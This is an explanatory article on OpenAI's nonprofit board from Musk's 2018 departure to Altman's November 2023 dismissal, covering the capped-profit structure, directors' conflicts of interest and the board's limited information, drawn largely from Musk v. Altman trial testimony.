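# OpenAI's nonprofit board from Musk's exit in 2018 to the November 2023 crisis

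## How did a nonprofit board come to control a profit-making company after Musk left?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk left its board in February 2018. From then until November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit (OpenAI, Inc.) held final authority over OpenAI's work. From March 2019, this included control of a company that took investors' money and limited their returns. On 17 November 2023 the board, which had shrunk to six people, dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, by which time most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left.

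Much of the evidence about this board comes from a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust (roughly, turning a charity's assets to private ends) and unjust enrichment. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was accused only of aiding and abetting the breach, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours before finding unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

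Because the outcome depended on timing, the jury did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the nonprofit. The trial left a large record of sworn testimony, emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's private journal. The testimony needs some care because witnesses were recalling events eight years old, and many had a great deal at stake. Musk's attorney put the possible value of Brockman's holding in OpenAI at more than $30 billion, according to the trial log in KTVU's *Live updates*. The emails and journal entries are probably better evidence of what people thought in 2017 and 2018, although each side has chosen which of them to publish and quote.

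### What a nonprofit's board does

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can replace them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in a venture-backed startup usually ask for board seats in return for the risk they take, and often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and steer decisions such as a sale of the company.

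A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their legal duty to its stated mission, and they appoint and dismiss the chief executive to serve that mission. If they neglect it, no investor can vote them out. Public officials have the authority to step in, in OpenAI's case the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, academics and a former OpenAI employee, described this arrangement in a letter to the two attorneys general.

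Altman saw the lack of shareholders as an advantage. "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders," he told *Vanity Fair* in 2015 (quoted in Fan and Nguyen). In an email to Musk that November, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he proposed a board of three (Musk, Sutskever and himself) that would elect two outsiders by majority vote. He also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The plan gave a few people broad discretion, including the power to choose their fellow board members. Fan and Nguyen think this should have raised concerns from the start, since Altman and Musk were both busy and had little experience running nonprofits.

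### Musk's departure

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than donations would supply. They agreed that they needed some kind of profit-making company but could not agree on who would control it.

Under the terms Musk set out in a September 2017 email, first-round investors, among whom he would hold a large majority, would appoint four directors. Common stockholders would elect three, and those seats would in practice belong to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that Musk defended the plan in the same way on the witness stand. Altman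 testified that Musk would not sign a contract committing him to give up control, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that some other structure could avoid this. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

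Musk seems to have left OpenAI's board by choice, although some timelines say the board "removed" him. His colleagues did consider removing him. Brockman wrote in his journal on 6 November 2017 that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI acknowledges in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that the co-founders privately discussed removing him that month. If the board then had the same five members as in early 2018, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had the votes to do it. But according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided it felt "wrong", and that Musk eventually left on his own. OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to prefer this account, but it fits what Musk wrote at the time. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", called the board situation "very weak",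 and warned that unless things changed he would cut his involvement to near zero and publicly reduce his association. He resigned within three weeks.

The public reason for Musk's departure was narrower. OpenAI (2018) announced on 20 February that Musk would leave the board but would "continue to donate and advise", and that his departure would eliminate a potential future conflict as Tesla, his car company, became more focused on AI. Testimony in 2026 supports the part about Tesla and shows that the conflict was more than potential. Brockman recalled Musk telling staff at a farewell meeting that OpenAI had no hope and that he would build AGI at Tesla, KTVU reported. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who was there, remembered worrying that Musk would now compete for the same engineers. OpenAI did not mention the failed negotiation over control. Musk testified that he began to lose confidence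 in Altman and Brockman during those talks, according to Bloomberg.

Altman said Musk's departure boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. He also said that people wondered how OpenAI would now raise money and whether Musk would take some kind of revenge. Musk had given about $38 million in all. He had ended his quarterly donations of $5 million in May 2017 but kept paying the office rent until 2020.

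Musk's exit left four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI still had to solve its funding problem. The founders had considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, an idea Musk first supported and then rejected. Altman had begun looking for an alternative before Musk resigned. In the exchange of 31 January, Brockman told Musk that Altman was already working on "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering."

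### The 2019 structure

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). LP stands for limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits but have no role in management.

OpenAI made the nonprofit the general partner of OpenAI LP, and investors and employees the limited partners. Investors bought a claim on future profits but got no vote on who ran the company. The nonprofit's directors kept that power. Under Musk's 2017 proposal, by contrast, shareholding would have determined most of the board seats. The quarrel probably shaped the later design, although the founders also had the nonprofit's existing mission to protect. Musk saw the announcement before OpenAI published it and, by OpenAI's account, asked only that it state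 clearly that he had no financial interest in the company.

It is not unusual for a nonprofit to control a business. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University who testified for OpenAI, called for-profit affiliates "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, citing Mozilla and Hershey. OpenAI's arrangement was more unusual for how much outside capital it was meant to attract and for the terms OpenAI asked investors to accept.

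The first of these concerned the company's purpose. The company's "primary fiduciary obligation", the legal duty that came before its others, was to advance the aims of the Charter, a statement of mission and principles that OpenAI had published in 2018. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI put the warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a competitive race that would make it hard to put safety first, even if investors then received reduced payouts or none.

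Two further rules applied to the directors themselves:

- Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time.
- Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the nonprofit's mission might conflict. OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example.

OpenAI listed eight directors in March 2019, three of them employees. If three directors, the largest possible minority, held stakes and the board had to decide whether to pay investors or spend the money on safety research, those three would have to stand aside. The other five would vote, and three of them could decide the matter if a simple majority was enough.

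As OpenAI announced it, the voting rule covered only financial stakes in the partnership. A director who ran a competing business, or who had close personal ties to an investor or a rival, could vote as long as he or she held no stake. OpenAI also did not explain who would decide whether a particular question involved a conflict. This mattered because it is often unclear in advance whether a business decision requires a choice between profit and mission.

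OpenAI promised that a majority of its board would be independent, meaning that they would hold no equity in OpenAI. At most companies, an independent director is someone who is not an employee and has no other significant tie to the company or its managers. By OpenAI's definition, even a chief executive could come close to qualifying. Altman has said repeatedly that he owns no direct stake, though he confirmed at trial that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he used to run. It is clearer to call directors whom OpenAI did not employ "outside directors" and to consider their other interests separately.

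### How the cap worked

The cap limited how much each investor could receive. OpenAI negotiated it with each limited partner in advance, and for the first round set it at 100 times the sum invested. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

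A hundredfold return is very rare, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. OpenAI's founders wrote that, if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff, and to set lower multiples in later rounds. A sceptic might say the cap cost investors nothing. It would benefit the public only if the company grew large enough to reach it and the cap was still in force by then.

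OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that gave all holders ordinary stock with no limit on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

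### Control on paper and in practice

Between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI added further companies to the structure. The nonprofit came to act through a wholly owned subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business. The business became a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit." Not For Private Gain argues that the agreement gave the company the same duty as the nonprofit, and that the subsidiary gave the nonprofit's board the power to enforce it. Because the attorneys general could supervise the board, they could also supervise the company through it.

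Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and by 2023 it had committed about $13 billion. Its terms were unusual for a lead investor. Fan and Nguyen note that it had no board seat, and that instead of ordinary shares it had a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it recovered a certain part of its investment. Microsoft had less formal authority over OpenAI's management than a venture capital firm would expect to have at a much smaller startup.

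On paper, the board therefore had extensive powers. It could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It managed the company through its own subsidiary, and board members without a financial stake in the company could refuse a payout. But the board did not control what OpenAI needed to keep operating, most obviously money. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, put the nonprofit's original funds at about $60 million, while Microsoft committed more than 200 times that amount.

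OpenAI's computing power also came largely from Microsoft. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and Fan and Nguyen report that a significant part of Microsoft's later investment was cloud computing rather than cash. If the board had fallen out with Microsoft, OpenAI would have risked losing both its main funder and its main supplier of computing power.

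Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and his colleagues had moved the employees and the intellectual property into the company after 2019 and treated the nonprofit as a "shell", as Michigan Public reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit had always controlled the company and had become far richer because of it. These claims are largely compatible, because the nonprofit could keep every legal right it had in 2019 while the people and assets it needed were elsewhere. Musk testified that he did not regard the 2019 and 2021 investments as a breach of trust, and that he objected to the later shift of most of the nonprofit's value into the company.

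The employees may have been the board's greatest weakness. OpenAI LP employed most of OpenAI's staff from the beginning, about 100 people in March 2019. Many of them held stakes whose value rose with the company's. They had signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, but they could still resign. On 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for each of them.

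## Who sat on the board from 2018 to 2022, and how were their conflicts of interest handled?

Between Musk's departure and the end of 2022, the board grew from four members to nine, six of whom did not work for OpenAI. OpenAI announced only some of the appointments, so the dates have to come from several sources. The most formal is the Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year. It lists everyone who was a director at any time in that year. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gathers the names from the returns for 2016 to 2024. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay written the day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber compared the returns with archived copies of OpenAI's website and directors' LinkedIn profiles.

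Most of the dates below are Loeber's. The exact leaving dates in 2023 come from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023).

| Director | Joined | Left | Occupation | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | November 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI from 2019 | Founder |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 | November 2023 | OpenAI's chief technology officer, later president | Founder |
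| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 | 29 November 2023 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Founder |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 | Autumn 2021 | Executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Seat came with a $30 million grant |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | 6 February 2023 | Co-founder of LinkedIn, venture capitalist | Not known |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Stayed on after November 2023 | Chief executive of Quora, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer | Joined after OpenAI said it would add a director |
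| Tasha McCauley | 2018 | 29 November 2023 | Technology entrepreneur | Not known |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | November 2019 | Formerly at the venture firm First Round, later led robotics projects at Google | Not known |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020 (disputed) | 25 February 2023 | Executive at Musk's companies, formerly a venture capitalist | Altman invited her |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | 31 May 2023 | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | Not known |
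| Helen Toner | September 2021 | 29 November 2023 | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, formerly at Open Philanthropy | Possibly on Karnofsky's recommendation |

Hoffman's LinkedIn profile lists him as joining the board in March 2018, but OpenAI did not name him in its tax return for that year, probably by oversight. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page of data from the return, OpenAI counted eight voting directors but named only seven besides Musk. Hoffman would be the eighth. OpenAI also counted six of the eight as independent, which fits if it left out only Brockman and Sutskever, who drew salaries. Altman was unpaid that year, so OpenAI could have counted him as independent.

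Sources conflict on when Zilis joined the board. OpenAI's announcement of 11 March 2019 listed her as a director, with a footnote saying the list was correct as of that day, but she testified that she joined in 2020. Loeber found that OpenAI's new homepage, published the same day as the announcement, listed Yoon and not Zilis. The 2019 tax return does the same. The returns are clearly fallible, but this one agrees with the homepage and Zilis's testimony, so the announcement was probably wrong or premature. If the announcement was right, Zilis was already a director when Microsoft made its first investment in 2019.

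### How the board chose its members

The directors elected one another. OpenAI stated in its 2023 return that the nonprofit's legal "members" elected the board, and that these members were the directors serving at the time. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, reports that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove a colleague. In February 2018 the three founders therefore had enough votes to fill any seat without Karnofsky's agreement. A year later, outside directors held five of the eight seats, and the founders could no longer win a vote by themselves.

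Much less is known about how the board found its candidates. Loeber could find no announcement of Hoffman's, Yoon's or McCauley's appointment. For most of the others, we can only guess from their careers what OpenAI wanted from them. D'Angelo had run engineering at Facebook and then his own company. Hurd knew Congress and the intelligence agencies. Toner worked on AI policy. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, she testified that most of her work at Georgetown concerned the "catastrophic risks" of AI.

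Hoffman had built a large company and could also help with funding. OpenAI named his charitable foundation as one of the first investors in OpenAI LP. OpenAI's rule on financial stakes was meant for situations close to this one, but it is unclear whether a stake held by a director's foundation counted as the director's own.

Zilis and Hurd were the only outside directors who were paid. According to ProPublica, the nonprofit paid Zilis $200,000 in 2020, and OpenAI's affiliated companies paid her $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. Hurd received about $67,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022.

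These payments may explain why OpenAI reported more independent directors in 2022 than in 2020. For tax purposes, a director is independent if, roughly, he or she draws no salary from the charity or its affiliates and has no substantial business dealings with them. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) lists only four of the eight directors as independent, as one would expect if Zilis's pay disqualified her along with the three founders. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022) lists six of nine, so OpenAI presumably no longer treated her fees, or Hurd's, as disqualifying. The 2020 board therefore lacked an independent majority by the tax authorities' definition, though OpenAI's 2019 promise of such a majority referred only to equity.

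The board also had a written conflict-of-interest policy that required directors to disclose their relevant interests every year. Enforcement seems to have been light. Siviq quotes OpenAI's 2018 description, which says that the chief operating officer reminded directors of the policy annually and answered their questions. The 2023 return has nearly the same sentence but assigns the job to the secretary. Chris Clark held both posts. He was therefore responsible for monitoring a board that included his own superiors, and he depended on directors to disclose their conflicts.

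When directors did disclose a financial interest, the process could work as intended. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman told the board they had money in Helion, a nuclear fusion company from which OpenAI was considering buying power, and did not vote on the deal. Personal relationships were harder to deal with, as the cases of Karnofsky and Zilis show.

### Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

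Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where it estimates they will do the most good. In March 2017 it recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) was open about mainly paying for influence. It wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, under which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

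According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, said Altman was relaxed about it and would have been glad to have Karnofsky, but was not selling a seat to close a deal. The commenter also thought it very hard to establish what difference any one director makes. That is probably true, so there is no good way to judge whether the seat was worth the money.

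Karnofsky had personal ties to OpenAI when he joined its board, and Open Philanthropy disclosed them. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. He also lived with Dario and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, both of whom advised Open Philanthropy. By 2018 Dario Amodei was a research director at OpenAI and one of its best-paid employees.

In early 2021 the Amodeis and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, resigned from OpenAI's board that autumn, citing the potential conflict. He seems to have remained a director for some months while his wife was helping to build Anthropic. It is not known whether he recused himself during that time from discussions and votes in which he had a personal interest. The 2019 voting rule covered only financial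 stakes, so it would not have required him to.

Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined at about the time Karnofsky left. OpenAI added her name to its website and removed his within the same few weeks. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat, which Loeber thought was permanent and described as "bought-and-paid-for".

I would not put it that strongly, and the documents do not support it.

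Open Philanthropy described a three-year grant, with a review at the end to consider renewal, and mentioned no right to name a successor. Those three years ended in 2020, and Karnofsky stayed for more than a year afterwards. A reader made much the same point beneath Loeber's essay. Toner also needed a majority, which meant five votes on a board of nine. Loeber dates her appointment to 8 September, apparently before Karnofsky left. He could plausibly have recommended her and voted for her, but that is different from handing her a seat.

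### Zilis and Musk

Zilis had been close to both OpenAI and Musk for years before she became a director. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer, but she chose to advise the organization for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk through OpenAI in 2016 and later worked for him at Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX. During the founders' negotiations in 2017, she carried messages between them. "They were kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes," she testified, as reported in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

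When Musk resigned from the board in February 2018, Zilis texted him asking whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and asked for guidance on "how to do right by you", according to Gold in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*. Musk answered "close and friendly" and added that he would try to bring three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Zilis suggested the same day that he might be able to get Sutskever.

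Zilis told the court that she had been trying to find out whether Musk still wanted to be involved, at a time when he and the others meant to stay on good terms. This may be partly true, but it does not explain the words "keep info flowing". The exchange took place about two years before she joined the board, so it cannot show what she did as a director. Altman, who invited her to join, knew that she worked for Musk but presumably did not know about the texts.

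Musk offered to be a sperm donor for Zilis in late 2020, while she was on the board, and she had twins in 2021. The two had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she did not tell the board. Local News Matters reported that she informed Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after *Business Insider* told her it was about to publish the story. Brockman, however, testified that he learned who the father was from public reporting, and that Zilis told him the children were conceived through IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic". Zilis said in court that she and Musk had a brief romantic encounter when they first met and then became friends.

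Brockman testified that some directors then wanted to remove her, but he and Altman voted to keep her. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said, according to Luciano-Adams. Press reports of the testimony don't give a vote count or mention any conditions on her staying, such as recusal from matters that affected Musk's companies. Removing her would have required five votes from the nine directors.

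There was a reasonable case for keeping her. The directors already knew that she worked for Musk, she had long experience of OpenAI, and Musk did not yet have an AI company competing directly with it. But OpenAI had said in 2018 that Tesla's AI work might create a conflict for Musk, and Karnofsky had left less than a year earlier because of his wife's company. Zilis had also kept the matter from the board for more than a year, and the decision to keep her depended heavily on the trust of two executives who were her friends.

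At trial, OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as an ally of Musk who kept doing his bidding inside OpenAI. They alleged that she knew about his plan for a rival company before it became public. In texts to a friend, Zilis wrote that she had to resign because his "effort has become well known", and that nothing could be done "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort". The first phrase suggests that she had known about the effort for some time, but it doesn't show how long.

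Zilis denied passing information to Musk. Asked whether funneling information to him was part of her job while she was a director, she answered "Certainly not", and she testified that she did not discuss her board work with him. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that when a lawyer asked about divided loyalties, Zilis said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

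Zilis's voting record is some evidence that she acted independently of Musk. She approved the Microsoft deals of 2021 and 2023, and in his lawsuit, Musk treated the second as the moment when the founders "stole the charity". A director who simply followed his wishes would probably have voted no. Her votes don't show whether she told him things in private, and both sides had an interest in that question. The more Musk had learned through Zilis, the easier it was for OpenAI to argue that he had sued too late, while Zilis had been a plaintiff alongside Musk before she dropped her claims. The most damaging messages quoted in the press date from before she joined the board, and the charge that she leaked information as a director remains unproven.

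### The dispute over effective altruism

After the board dismissed Altman, critics questioned the directors' links with effective altruism. Loeber pointed out that Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. Another of the six worked for Open Philanthropy. He called GovAI "highly ideological" and argued that two directors with such similar commitments would vote alike too predictably. He also saw a possible commercial conflict, because Open Philanthropy was linked to Anthropic through Karnofsky. He thought McCauley, at least, should have given up her seat to someone more independent.

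An OpenAI lawyer raised the same connections when questioning Sutskever under oath in October 2025, asking about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy and then about Karnofsky's marriage and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had served on the board with Toner for two years, said he had only "vague knowledge" of her association with Open Philanthropy.

Readers who replied to Loeber questioned who gets to decide that an organisation is "highly ideological", and one said that Open Philanthropy appeared to have been a bystander in the crisis. A more basic objection is that a charity's directors are supposed to care about its mission, and OpenAI's was to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. A shared concern about catastrophic risk is therefore not a conflict of interest in the way that a stake in a competitor is. The founders also knew the outlook they were inviting onto the board, since Open Philanthropy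 had written in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned" with it.

The possible commercial conflict deserves more weight, but the evidence for it is thin. The link runs through the director of Toner's former employer to his wife's company, Anthropic. Loeber did not show that Toner or McCauley stood to gain from Anthropic's success, and he wrote that he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict. His worry about two like-minded directors is stronger as a point about the board's size. In 2022 Toner and McCauley had two of the nine votes and could decide very little without persuading several colleagues.

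## How much did the board know about the company it controlled?

In 2022 any five of OpenAI's nine directors could have replaced Sam Altman as chief executive. To judge whether they should, they had to know what the company was doing, but the six who did not work there relied mostly on Altman and his executives for that information. Toner, McCauley and Zilis testified in Musk v. Altman that he had not kept them informed about important matters. Altman said there had been misunderstandings and denied being dishonest.

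### How information reached the directors

It is not publicly known how often the board met. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever in his October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony taken before the trial), Sutskever said he did not remember, but that it could be determined. At least one meeting lasted six hours, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Several details below also come from Hagey, who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman.

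Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Toner, who he believed lived in Washington at least part of the time, attended some meetings in person. He had little contact with either of them in 2023. The lawyer questioning him was presumably trying to show that the outside directors were too remote from OpenAI to judge it. Sutskever said they "seemed to have some familiarity" with its operations, but that the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

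Directors normally do most of their work in meetings. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and does not manage the organisation itself. But a board can oversee officers only if they are frank with it. "Our primary way to do that was being called into question," McCauley said of the board's duty to oversee the company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions.

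The board had some advisers by November 2023. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, interviewed "advisors to the prior Board", but OpenAI did not name them in its summary of the investigation or say when they began. There is no public sign that any staff answered to the board rather than to Altman. OpenAI added a hotline for anonymous reports and more board committees only after the investigation ended in March 2024. Before that, an employee who wanted to warn the outside directors probably had to approach one personally.

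Three of the directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI every day. When former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they generally mean its outside members, whom any of these three could have told. The outside directors could also have asked for more information. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, said he found that the board had not tried the model and did not know about ways to get around its safeguards, though directors could presumably have had access if they had asked.

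### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a 2024 interview (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath, saying she had seen screenshots there. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being "very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

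Zilis supported her account, testifying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch of that size "without any semblance of board communication". She said this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. "Entire" can't be exact, since Altman was on the board. Zilis considered Altman a friend, which makes her criticism more credible, but she was also close to Musk, whose lawyers represented her at trial.

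Altman does not seem to have disputed that the outside directors got no notice of ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI did not respond when *Fortune* asked about Toner's interview. The best defence is that hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the launch to matter. *The Atlantic* reported that staff thought of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Whether the silence was a serious lapse depends partly on what executives normally told the directors. Leaving out ChatGPT would be strange if they briefed the board on most new products, and less strange if board meetings were mainly about money and corporate structure. In the second case, though, the outside directors would have known little about the technology they were supposed to oversee.

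### Safety reviews of GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that its procedures became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said there was no clear-cut way to test whether an AI model was safe, because making one was "more like alchemy than chemistry".

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one had been approved. There should be a written record of each approval, which would make this dispute the easiest to settle, but those records are not public. Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on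 multiple occasions".

Around the same time, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft did this through its Bing search engine. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed to set "strong precedents" before its models became more powerful, TechCrunch reported. She did not think this model posed a huge risk.

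Microsoft carried out the release, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. According to TBPN Digest, neither he nor Brockman mentioned the breach during the six-hour board meeting that followed, and an outside director heard about it only afterwards, in a hallway conversation. Their silence counts against them only if they knew about the breach by then. They probably did, since it was OpenAI's own review process that was breached, but this is not certain.

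Altman has responded to all of this in general terms. In court he said "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) of The Verge. A misunderstanding could explain why he reported three approvals instead of one, particularly if the reviews were as informal as Toner described, but it is a weaker explanation for why he left out the release in India.

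### The Startup Fund and Helion

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund, a venture fund, in 2021. TBPN Digest reports that a director overheard something about it at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, also drawing on Hagey, says the director learned that the fund's profits were allegedly not going to the intended investors. After months of what Futurism calls "obfuscation," the board established that Altman himself owned the $175 million fund.

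Toner said that Altman had not told the board this, although he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he had been its general partner temporarily, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences".

The two accounts are mostly consistent. Altman agrees that he held the fund, but his explanation does not address Toner's complaint, which was about disclosure. He could easily have told the directors in 2021 about a tax arrangement that earned him nothing. Legal ownership of a fund carrying OpenAI's name seems to fall under the yearly disclosure policy even if the owner took no profit. Altman may have thought of it as paperwork and never considered whether it needed disclosing, which would be careless but not deceitful.

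Altman and Brockman disclosed their stakes in Helion, the fusion company, and did not vote on the proposed deal with it. Zilis testified that the proposal was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", because Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale. She thought it was unlike any other deal the board had considered, and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach, Local News Matters reported. Zilis resigned in February 2023, so the proposal had presumably reached the directors by then.

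Altman confirmed at trial that he owns about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. He said that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with the company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's business with the payments company Stripe and the chip startup Cerebras, and that Altman has a financial stake in both. Altman said about such deals in general that he disclosed his conflicts, recused himself, and left the decision to the boards concerned.

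Recusal keeps an interested director out of the vote, but it does less to limit that director's influence over how a proposal reaches the board, or over the staff who have to assess a deal with a supplier when their chief executive owns a third of it. Outside directors with no staff of their own would have found it hard to get a second opinion on nuclear fusion. Even so, Zilis and her colleagues knew about the ownership stakes and had the chance to say no, whereas they did not know that the Startup Fund raised a possible conflict of interest.

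### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, days before the board dismissed Altman. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors no review was needed.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This appears to be the same episode that Sutskever described in a memo to the outside directors that autumn, which accused Altman of lying to Murati about the lawyer Jason Kwon's opinion on the safety review. OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter".

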